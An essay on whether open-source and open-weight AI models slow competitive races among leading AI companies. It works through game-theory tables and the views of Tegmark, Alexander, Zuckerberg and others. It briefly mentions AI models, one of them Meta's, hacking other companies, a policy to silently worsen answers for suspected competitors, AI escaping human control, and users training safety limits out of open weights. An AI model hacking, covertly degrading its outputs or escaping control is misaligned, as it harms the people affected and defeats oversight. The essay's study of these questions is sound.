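# Open-source AI as a counterweight to competitive races among large technology companies: the Moloch argument and its limits

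## What is a Moloch-style race, and what counts as open-source AI?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, and each has reason to fear that a rival will get ahead. Many people in the field believe this fear drives all of them to move faster and take fewer precautions than any would choose if it could set the pace for everyone. They often call this a Moloch problem, or a multipolar trap, in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, but all end up worse off and none can stop alone.

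One proposed remedy is open-source AI. Supporters argue that if developers publish their models for anyone to download, study and improve, no company can keep the technology to itself, so companies have much less reason to race for it. Opponents answer that free models allow more competitors to join the race. The proposal claims both that openness spreads power over AI more widely and that it slows the race. People often conflate these claims, but either could be true without the other. For example, power would be spread more widely among two hundred competing firms than among three, but the firms might not develop AI any more slowly.

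### The trap in numbers

Suppose two companies are developing similar models, and each must choose whether to be careful or to rush. A careful company spends extra months on testing and holds back whatever fails. A company that rushes skips most of this and releases its model. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company overall, with company A's number first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
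|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing, because it reaches the market first. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore gets one point more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. A company that switches to being careful on its own falls from 1 to 0, so neither can reach the better outcome alone. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

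Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order is an assumption about AI companies and could be wrong. If rushing alone brought 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rival could copy the product within weeks, care would be the best reply to care. Two companies that trusted each other could then both stay careful. (Two that did not would still both rush, because 1 still beats 0.)

The same logic applies with more players, but it is harder to escape. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who popularises the idea, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that Moloch is usually a "multi-way prisoner's dilemma". *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so a thousand polluting farms earn nothing. A filter that costs $300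 a month removes a farm's waste, and if all the farms install one, each earns $700.

Suppose k farms switch off their filters. Each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm that still filters earns 700 − k. A farm that switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, so it gains $299 however many others have already switched off. Once more than 300 farms have done so, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, but none of them gains by switching back. In Alexander's story the farmers sign a pact to filter, one holds out and earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the pact collapses. On a lake with 300 farms or fewer there would be no trap, because if every farm polluted, each would lose no more than the filter costs. An AI developer is in the farmer's position to the extent that it saves the whole cost of care by rushing and bears only a small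 part of the added danger.

### The name, and what holds such traps back

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in the second part of his poem "Howl" (1956), where Moloch stands for factories, banks, armies and "stunned governments". Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. He grants that nobody believes in the demon, but says that picturing the system as an agent brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent". The essay illustrates this with an imaginary country where every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone obeys the rule despite hating it, even though the country has no dictator.

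Alexander generalises from such cases to competitions for some good X in which competitors can sacrifice another value to gain a little more X. Those who do so prosper, and the rest follow or disappear. Everyone ends up with about the same rank as before, but the other value is gone. For AI companies, X might be capability or market share, and the value at risk is time for testing.

Plenty of competitions never go that far, and Alexander offers four reasons. One is spare resources, which let competitors pursue aims that do not help them win. Alexander expects competitors to multiply until they have used up the surplus, and to do so faster if minds become software that anyone can copy. Physical limits also restrain competitors. A slave owner who works people to death loses their labour, so even a ruthless one has a reason to allow some rest. But technology shifts such limits, since software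 can do an engineer's job without needing sleep.

The need to please customers or voters also restrains competitors, but only from doing harm that those people can detect. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens drinkers, who know nothing about it. Until regulators catch up, growers who refuse the pesticide lose out to those who use it, and new technology keeps creating similar gaps in regulation. The buyer of an AI service will soon notice a wrong answer, but has little way to notice a danger to people elsewhere.

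That leaves coordination, by which Alexander means governments, contracts, guilds and shared norms that change what a player gains by defecting. The blogger thezvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, notes that Alexander treats this as the only one of the four that might last. Technology cuts both ways here. It makes agreements easier to reach and to police, but it also produces markets that no authority can shut down, and a machine intelligence stronger than everyone else combined would have no need to keep an agreement. (Alexander's own hope is for a superintelligence that looks after human values.)

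### Are companies selfish enough for the trap?

Some critics object that Alexander's players care about almost nothing except themselves. They argue that players who were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 could escape many of the traps. In the country of electric shocks, a family can agree to stop enforcing the rule among themselves, then bring in friends one at a time. The fish farmers can sign a contract that takes effect only when every farm has signed, with a court to fine anyone who cheats. A farmer who signs can then expect $700, while one who refuses stays at zero. thezvi adds that real competition is seldom perfect, and that kingdoms do not reliably expand to breaking point, nor do poisons keep getting into the coffee.

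The payoff table gives a rough test of the 95 per cent claim. Suppose each company values its rival's payoff at some fraction w of its own. Rushing raises a company's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3, whatever the rival does, so care is the better choice only if 3w is greater than 1. That requires w to be above one third, far more than 5 per cent. But a 5 per cent weight on harm to the public can be enough. If rushing also exposes outsiders to harm worth 30 on the same scale, a company with that weight counts the harm as 1.5, which exceeds its gain of 1, so it stays careful.

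So the objection is strong wherever the people in charge can act on a modest concern for everyone else. It is weaker for companies that answer to investors. Their executives may care a great deal, but a board can replace them and shareholders can move their money to the rival that ships first. Founders who keep voting control have more freedom to act on that concern, as do companies whose charters require them to weigh a public purpose. The contract that rescues the fish farmers is also harder to write for AI, because no single court has authority over both American and Chinese developers, and competition law makes rivals wary of agreeing to hold back products.

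Repeated interaction also offers weaker protection in an AI race. People who deal with each other repeatedly cooperate partly because anyone who cheats will have to face the others again. A company that expects the winner of this round to be out of reach has less reason to worry about the next one. Even thezvi, who thinks Moloch mostly loses, does not extend that optimism to very powerful AI.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

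How openness could affect a race depends on what developers release. The core of a language model is its weights, also called parameters. These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private, publish them, or publish them with what others need to reproduce them.

| What a user can do | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source (strict sense) |
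|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on their own hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it if the developer withdraws it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train it further for a new purpose | Only as the owner's service allows | Yes, within the licence | Yes, for any purpose |
| Study the training code and a full account of the data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Build an equivalent model | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

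Claude and GPT are closed models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes them as available only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the owner's computers. The owner sets the price and decides who gets access, but can lose that control. In 2026 a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), cites the order in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) as a preview of how states could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip.

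Nobody can recall an open-weight model in that way once people have downloaded it. The best-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Their licences differ in ways that matter to a would-be competitor. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model, whereas Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. A model can also change category. Willison (2026) reported at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot first offered that model through its own API in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

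The strict sense of "open source" comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its AI definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

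The Open Source Initiative's definition does not require developers to release all their training data. A hospital cannot lawfully publish its patients' records, and the Initiative wants open-source medical AI to be possible, so developers can describe data in detail instead when the law keeps it private. According to the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

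In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* reported that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data information that the Initiative's definition asks for. Some models outside that group are fully open. Mozilla describes a national model whose weights, data and training code were released by a Swiss public consortium, and Lambert lists several others, mainly as research tools. But people who propose open-source AI as an answer to the race among the largest companies mostly mean open-weight models.

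What a developer releases affects both competition and power. A rival that downloads the weights has a working product at once but must still find out how to train the next one. The code and data information would give it much of the method. As for power, the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that when developers withhold code and data, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

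Supporters often say they want AI to be decentralised, which can mean several things. The proposal concerns development by many independent groups that can build on one another's released work, because this changes how many groups compete and who holds the results. Engineers also use the word for training a single model on machines in many places. Independent groups don't need to train this way, and a single company could do so while keeping the weights secret. Landay uses "decentralized AI" to mean models that people run on their own computers or servers instead of renting.

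Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the closed models in late 2026 and hold the top places on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads the open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

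## How do Max Tegmark and others describe the AI race as a Moloch problem?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is among the best-known people to apply Alexander's image of Moloch to AI companies. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In late March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to a listener's summary, *The case for halting AI development*, Tegmark recorded a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman a few hours before the letter came out. The episode was released that April, and its podcast page lists *Meditations on Moloch* among the works mentioned.

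### Why executives don't slow down alone

Tegmark sees the heads of the top AI companies as idealists who believe in the technology's promise but are stuck in a race to the bottom, according to *Max Tegmark*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the interview. In a clip of the interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both acknowledge great risks and want to slow down once the technology gets scary. But he says commercial pressure pushes them to go "a little faster than they're comfortable with".

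Investors can replace an executive who slows down alone and loses market share. Tegmark therefore wanted public pressure on the whole sector, so that Microsoft, Google and Meta would pause together and no executive would have to explain to shareholders why a rival was pulling ahead. During the six-month pause, laboratories could agree on safety measures and governments could change the incentives.

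Tegmark cites social media as a precedent. Companies found that angry users stay longer and see more advertisements, and he argues that none could switch to "a less creepy algorithm" without losing revenue to the others. He also lists three things that safety researchers had long warned against: teaching an AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, and letting it learn how to manipulate people. Developers had done all three by 2023. This shows that warnings alone did little to restrain them, but not that they wanted to hold back.

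The evidence is mixed on whether AI executives are racing reluctantly. Tegmark's October 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, quotes Altman describing the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". It also notes that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had endorsed a declaration ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They had therefore admitted the danger, but the leading companies also aimed openly at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at virtually every mental task, and OpenAI had written that its creation would be difficult to stop. An executive who believes that, and who thinks their own company is the most careful, has a reason to want to lead the race. The difference matters for any remedy, because a reluctant racer would welcome a rule that binds everyone, while a willing one would lobby against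 it. Tegmark's own tone had hardened by then, and he told the senators that "perverse profit incentives drive reckless, runaway scaling".

No pause followed. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* reported that by September 2023, Google was preparing its Gemini model and OpenAI had introduced a new image generator. Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. The Moloch account predicts this response to a non-binding request, but the same thing would have happened if the executives had never wanted to stop. Tegmark still considered the letter a success because it had made worry about AI respectable.

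### Profit as a goal pursued too far

Mark Carrigan, who teaches education at the University of Manchester, objected to the Moloch vocabulary in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* (Carrigan, 2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across nearly all mental work.) Carrigan was struck that a scientist would explain competition between capitalist firms with a figure from folklore rather than with political economy. He quotes the line that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it" and thinks Tegmark at times means a real force in the world. Blaming a demon removes the need to ask who owns the companies or who profits from the race.

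That complaint is fair for some passages, but Tegmark does discuss capitalism at some length in the interview. According to Video Highlight, he compares it to an AI that pursues a single goal too far. He illustrates this with a traveller whose destination is 100 km away and whose heading is off by five degrees. For the first 99.6 km, every step brings the traveller closer, until the destination is less than 9 km away. After that, every step leads away from it, and at about 199 km the traveller is as far off as at the start. The error hardly mattered early on, and it would have stayed small if the traveller had stopped or corrected course.

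Tegmark, who studied economics in Stockholm, regards profit as a goal that was nearly right. He credits the pursuit of it with making economies more efficient for a long time. But companies that kept pursuing it then damaged the environment and grew powerful enough to influence the officials who were supposed to correct them, which economists call regulatory capture. He fears that a superintelligent system with one fixed objective would follow the same pattern and be far better at resisting correction.

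Concerns about regulatory capture and about the race suggest conflicting remedies. Open-source AI looks attractive if the problem is that companies outgrow their regulators, because it helps to have many modest developers instead of a few giants. But if no company can slow down alone, it helps to put every developer under the same rules, which is easier with five developers than with five thousand. Enforcing common rules also requires a strong regulator, which gives companies more reason to try to capture it. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits and licences more easily than small ones, so rules meant to slow the race could end up protecting its leaders.

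Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen backs open-source AI to keep a few big companies and government agencies from controlling access to the most advanced research. When Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly defended the company, Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, saw reasons both for and against openness. In an April 2023 talk, published as STVP's *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), he said the reason to open AI was to prevent a concentration of power among those who build it, but that it would be irresponsible to release very powerful future models. He added that current models were not yet that capable. OpenAI had already closed its models by then, so the danger he described can hardly be the full explanation.

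### Which models Tegmark would keep closed

Tegmark and Fridman discussed open source for only six and a half minutes of a conversation that lasted more than two and a half hours. Tegmark called MIT the cradle of the open-source movement and, according to Video Highlight's summary, supported open source in general. But he thought GPT-4 was too powerful to give away, because people could use such a model to spread misinformation or write cyberweapons. He worried more that someone would use it as a "bootloader", a small program that starts a bigger one, to build a stronger AI that could act on the internet and manipulate people.

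Misuse is a different objection from bootloading because it depends on what a model can do for a criminal today, and a developer can test for at least some of that before release. Bootloading depends on what other developers can make from the model later, which is much harder to test and directly affects how many groups can join the race.

In September 2023 Tegmark went further, calling for strict control of open-source models in comments to the *Guardian*. In The Decoder's paraphrase, he likened sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. The comparison is right that nobody can recall a blueprint or a set of weights once it is shared. But it is misleading because a weapon blueprint has hardly any use except to make the weapon, whereas people use language models mostly for ordinary work, so a ban on sharing them would prevent far more legitimate use.

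His Senate statement a month later was more measured. In it, he proposed requiring developers of highly capable general-purpose systems to get a licence before deployment. Auditors would assess the danger of publishing the weights, which he called "an irreversible act", and the licence would set any limits on publication that the assessment called for. A company could still release a model that passed.

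The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and GPT-4 is now an outdated one. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed frontier, which is more than three years past GPT-4, so Tegmark's 2023 exception would now cover every leading open-weight model. No release so far has led to the loss of control he feared, which suggests that GPT-4 was too low a threshold. But this is much weaker evidence about models that can do most of a researcher's job.

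### An arms race or a suicide race

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race. He told Fridman that anyone who builds AGI soon, as a black box they don't understand, will lose control of it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains something. If he is right, the trap works differently from the prisoner's dilemma in the payoff table, as some rough numbers show.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but a hurried AGI has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, in which case everyone loses 100. If company B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too. If A rushes instead, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting 4 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, which averages −1.2. A therefore stays careful even without a law requiring it. But if B is rushing, everyone already faces the danger. A then averages −5 by holding back and about −4 by rushing too, provided that a second racer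 doesn't add to the risk. It is now stable for both companies to be careful, and also for both to rush. They mostly need a way to change course together, which the 2023 letter tried to supply.

The argument depends heavily on this proviso. If A's own system brings a separate 5 per cent chance of disaster, A's average payoff from joining in is almost −9, and A does better to stop even if B carries on. A company that fully accepted Tegmark's premise would therefore often have a selfish reason to quit. Those that keep going must think the danger is smaller than he does, or that they add little to it, or trust themselves to keep control where a rival would not. Tegmark seems to see this, since he puts much of his effort into telling investors and the public how fast and how dangerous the technology is. That effort would be wasted on people who already knew and simply could not stop.

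By 2024 Tegmark was urging governments to forgo AGI and instead develop "tool AI", by which he meant systems that their makers can show to be controllable. As with aircraft and medicines, a company would have to demonstrate that its product was safe, with a numerical bound on the risk, before releasing it. He argued that China and the United States would both have reason to accept this, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something it cannot control.

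Critics objected that Tegmark's definition of a "tool" includes any controllable autonomous agent, although people usually take a tool to be something that doesn't act on its own. The term can therefore look like a new name for safe AI, with little guidance on how to build it. They also argued that a good enough tool could help someone build uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that sensible standards would forbid wholly unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. That answer creates a problem for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the limits away. A developer could safely publish the weights of a tool AI only if the AI stayed harmless after any modification that users could afford to make.

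Another objection comes from people who think permanent authoritarian rule, by a state or a company that controls advanced AI, is more likely than a loss of control, and who want their own side to build AGI first. Tegmark answered that even they should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thought rival powers could keep improving controllable tools and deter one another as nuclear states do. That would hold off conquest from abroad but do little to stop a government or company from dominating people at home, which is the danger that most worries supporters of open source. Tegmark has since debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on whether to ban superintelligence altogether. Their exchange, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, also covers liability, safety standards and China.

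### What each escape assumes

Proposals for escaping the trap differ because their supporters disagree about what causes it. Alexander thinks it persists because no one has power over all the competitors, so his solution is a single power strong enough to coordinate everyone, ideally a superintelligence that cares about human values. This would end the race if it arrived, but someone has to build it, and the chance to choose its values gives competitors more reason to want to be first. Anyone who accepts Tegmark's view that a hurried builder will lose control has to reject this solution, at least for now.

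Tegmark believes that people have beaten Moloch many times without a single ruler. In the interview he mentions evolved compassion, gossip that exposes cheats, and legal systems that make strangers behave decently. He also cites biologists, who refrained from altering human heredity although they could have done it. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because few of those biologists had investors expecting a return on billions of dollars. He argues that the AI trap persists because each company expects the others to continue, and because regulators are too slow and often lack the technical background to catch up. Shared standards would address the first problem. "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause", he told the *Guardian*, since companies would have to stop until their systems met them.

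The standards would still need enforcing. Clearer Thinking's episode with Boeree distinguishes "high-trust" solutions, such as a voluntary pause, from "trustless" ones. Tegmark's Senate proposals rely less on trust. Developers would register large purchases of computing power and large training runs, so that a regulator could see who was still racing. They would also be liable for harm their systems cause. Liability works on a company even when its rivals are reckless, because the company must pay for damage that would otherwise fall on outsiders, as if each fish farm had to pay for the waste it put in the lake. It fails when the damage is greater than the company could pay, and extinction is the extreme case. Both measures also suit closed models better than open ones. Modifying a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so it could easily go unregistered,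 and a developer that is liable for whatever strangers do with its weights has a strong reason not to publish them.

People who want to disperse AI through open source think companies are trapped in the race because the winner will own something nobody else has. Their remedy has an advantage over the other two because it requires neither a world authority nor trust between rivals. But it assumes that the companies are racing mostly for exclusive ownership, and that a lead of a few months is worth little by itself. It also assumes that the main danger lies in who controls AI. If Tegmark is right that nobody could control a hastily built AGI, spreading it among more owners would not make it safer, and dispersal could help only by slowing down its developers.

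## Why would open-source AI weaken the race or the companies that lead it?

OpenAI's founders made an early case for spreading AI widely. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) encouraged its researchers to publish, offered to share any patents, and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same sentence with a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely". Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, told Altman (2016) in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* that the organisation's purpose was to keep AI from becoming "concentrated in the hands of a few". He worried that whoever held a very powerful system might misuse it, or that a dictator might steal it.

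*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders compared having a few AI systems controlled by big corporations with having many independent ones. They thought having many would be safer because the systems would check one another. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether open AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs would "work to stop the occasional bad actors" (quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander, 2015).

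These points concern who holds AI, so the claim that companies will develop it more slowly needs a separate argument.

### Two arguments from the same releases

The argument that openness slows the race (the prize argument) has these steps:

1. When developers release capable models and methods openly, rivals can match a new closed model sooner.
2. The sooner rivals match it, the less its owner earns from having been first.
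3. The less a company earns from being first, the less it gains by skipping safety work to get there.
4. Companies therefore have less reason to cut corners.

The argument that openness spreads power (the power argument) begins with the same releases but goes elsewhere:

1. When developers release capable models openly, many organisations hold copies that nobody can take back.
2. An organisation that has a capable model, or can get one elsewhere, can refuse a supplier's terms.
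3. A company can dictate terms only to those who cannot refuse them.
4. No company can therefore dictate terms.

The power argument only requires an open model that is acceptable to customers. A hospital that can do its paperwork with a year-old open model can turn down a supplier that doubles its prices. The prize argument requires an open model that gets close enough to the frontier, soon enough, to reduce the leader's earnings, and the hospital's year-old model might not do that.

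### How a smaller prize could make companies careful

Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million for every month that nobody else has a comparable model. If rivals need twelve months to match its model, the lead is worth $120 million, but if open releases help them do so in four, it is worth $40 million.

Now suppose two evenly matched companies are competing for that lead. Skipping safety tests raises a company's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent if the other is careful, but costs it an average of $15 million in accidents and lawsuits. With $120 million at stake, the better chance is worth $30 million, so each company skips the tests. Their chances are then even again and both pay for the accidents, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With $40 million at stake, the better chance is worth only $10 million. Each company then does better to test, whatever its rival does, so the prize effect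 removes the dilemma without any agreement.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are less likely to race to the bottom on safety when being first brings little advantage. Companies that arrive later can even do better than the leader, since they learn from its research and its customers' reactions.

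But openness removes only some of a leader's advantages. Askell and colleagues list patents and secrets, the difficulty customers have in switching, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. An open release mainly removes the secrecy. If half the customers stayed with the leader for the rest of the year after rivals had caught up, the lead in the example would still bring in $80 million. Skipping tests would then gain $20 million, so both companies would again have an incentive to skip them.

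### When a shorter lead makes a company hurry

The example treats the race as a contest for one prize. Askell and colleagues point out that the race may instead have no end, with companies competing to stay ahead. They expect a company in such a race to speed up, especially if its rivals are close.

Suppose the leading company can release a new model every six months without safety tests, or every eight months with them. It earns its extra $10 million only in months when rivals haven't matched its latest model. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

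| Months rivals need to match a release | Extra income without tests | Extra income with tests | Gain from skipping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

If rivals need twelve months to copy the company, it is always ahead and loses nothing by testing. If they need four months, it is ahead for eight months of the year without tests but only six with them. Suppose untested releases cost it $15 million a year in accidents and lawsuits. It would then test when rivals need twelve months and stop testing when they need four, which is the reverse of what happened in the one-off race. If rivals need only two months, it would test again, because such a short lead isn't worth the accidents. Open releases could therefore make the race worse when they cut copying time from twelve months to four, but better when they cut it to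 two.

Which effect is stronger therefore depends on whether companies compete for one decisive prize or for a lead they must keep renewing. In a perpetual race, it also depends on how long rivals take to catch up compared with the time between releases, and on how much each month in the lead is worth. If each month ahead brought in $20 million instead of $10 million, the company in the table would skip its tests even with rivals two months behind. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes that others copy innovations within months but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against rules that would delay releases, so he had a reason to stress the value of speed. Still, he is a prominent supporter of open source, and he evidently doesn't expect quick copying to make companies relax.

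An experiment suggests that a company's position in the race may matter as well as the size of the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The planned comparison between levels of risk did not come out as predicted, and players' own attitudes to risk did not play the expected role. If companies behave like the players, open models could reduce the pressure on a trailing company to neglect safety, because it could download much of what it lacks, but they could also make leaders easier to overtake. However, volunteers in a game have no investors or safety staff. A better test would be whether leading companies spend more or less time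 on safety work after the release of a strong open model.

Slowing the race and reducing concentration may be conflicting goals. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one company far ahead, and that a leader with a large margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. A secure monopolist might therefore be both the most careful developer and the one best able to dictate terms.

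### How power can spread while the race goes on

The power argument can hold even when the prize argument fails, as in the table's four-month case. Customers can get a comparable model elsewhere within four months of each release, so no supplier can impose harsh terms on them for long, but the leading company still skips its tests.

Zuckerberg's essay takes roughly this position. He wants to spread superintelligence widely so that people and institutions keep one another in check, and he wants American companies to release models without delay. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, whereas courts would become fairer if everyone had one.

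The courtroom comparison works best where one side's strength cancels the other's. In court, a judge also applies rules that bind both sides. The comparison is weaker for pathogens, because a defender with an equally good AI may still need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. For biological and chemical threats, he proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and he says Meta should change its approach if harmful cases begin to appear.

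He also describes how the balance could collapse. An AI that improved itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity, and outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that several laboratories reach that stage together, and that most computing power go to tasks that people direct. Alexander raised a similar problem in 2015. He granted that openness would make sense if AI progressed slowly and remained easy to control, because nobody could then gain too much power by being the only one to have it. But he thought a sudden jump was likely enough to make OpenAI's plan reckless.

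Critics of Zuckerberg's essay mostly attack its assumption that people will control the AI systems they own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him asking what makes Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. Platformer similarly objects that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who has power. These objections show that the power argument, even if correct, wouldn't resolve Tegmark's main worry, but they don't refute the argument itself, which concerns relations among people.

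Yann LeCun made a more modest version of the argument when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he thought it would be a "catastrophe" if a few companies on the American West Coast and in China controlled people's "entire digital diet". The Decoder reported his warning that regulating open-source AI would produce that result. He was still making the case in January 2026, when CFA Institute (2026) quoted him as saying that people need many different AI assistants for the same reason they need diverse news media. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or a slower race, but it does require the available assistants to differ, and a thousand products built on the same open model might all have the same slant.

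Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned with who gets to do research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He thinks this makes central control look sensible, but that people seldom ask about its downsides. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, which shows that outsiders can restrain a closed company. But Konwinski, who writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

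### Shared work, inspection and the freedom to leave

Supporters also make several practical claims, many of which appear in an open letter that technology companies issued on 24 July 2026. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the original 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. A later copy from Microsoft (2026) lists more than 200, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic is not on either list.

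According to the letter, open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. An essay from about 2024 by Chatham House, a British think tank, gives examples of such shared work. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages, and Google published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Because this kind of sharing saves groups from repeating each other's work, smaller ones can take part, which supports the power argument. Its effect on the race can vary, because a company can spend the money it saves on testing or on releasing its next model sooner.

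The letter also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open model and help fix it. Konwinski compares this with medicine and aviation, which he says became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Having the weights lets researchers run tests that an owner might not allow. But The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* says that even a model's outputs are nearly impossible to explain, so inspecting a model is much harder than reading ordinary software. Fixing a flaw also does little to stop people who want to exploit it, since they can keep the old copy. Even the letter describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

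Customers are harder to lock in if they can run a model themselves or hire someone else to run it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter mainly because it sees openness as a path to safety and security. But its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), says in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the important question for a developer is whether they could switch to a different model. He also warns that control is moving to the software around the model, which decides what an application can access, remember and do. He compares its users to farmers who bought their tractors outright but found that the manufacturer had kept the keys to the software. This weakens the second step of the power argument, because a company whose records sit inside one supplier's system may be unable to leave, even if a dozen equivalent models are free to download.

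The freedom to leave could also encourage safety, but only for some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives its weights away would have even less incentive to invest, because it earns no fees from those who download them, although the agencies could do more of the safety training themselves. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which matter most in the argument about racing.

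### Linux and the cost of the next model

Zuckerberg has often compared open AI models with Linux, the free operating system that now runs most cloud computers and all of the world's top 500 supercomputers. Linux began as one programmer's project, and thousands of people improved it until it displaced expensive commercial systems. No company can withhold it from the others. If AI followed the same path, an open model would become the common base, and companies would compete over what they built on it.

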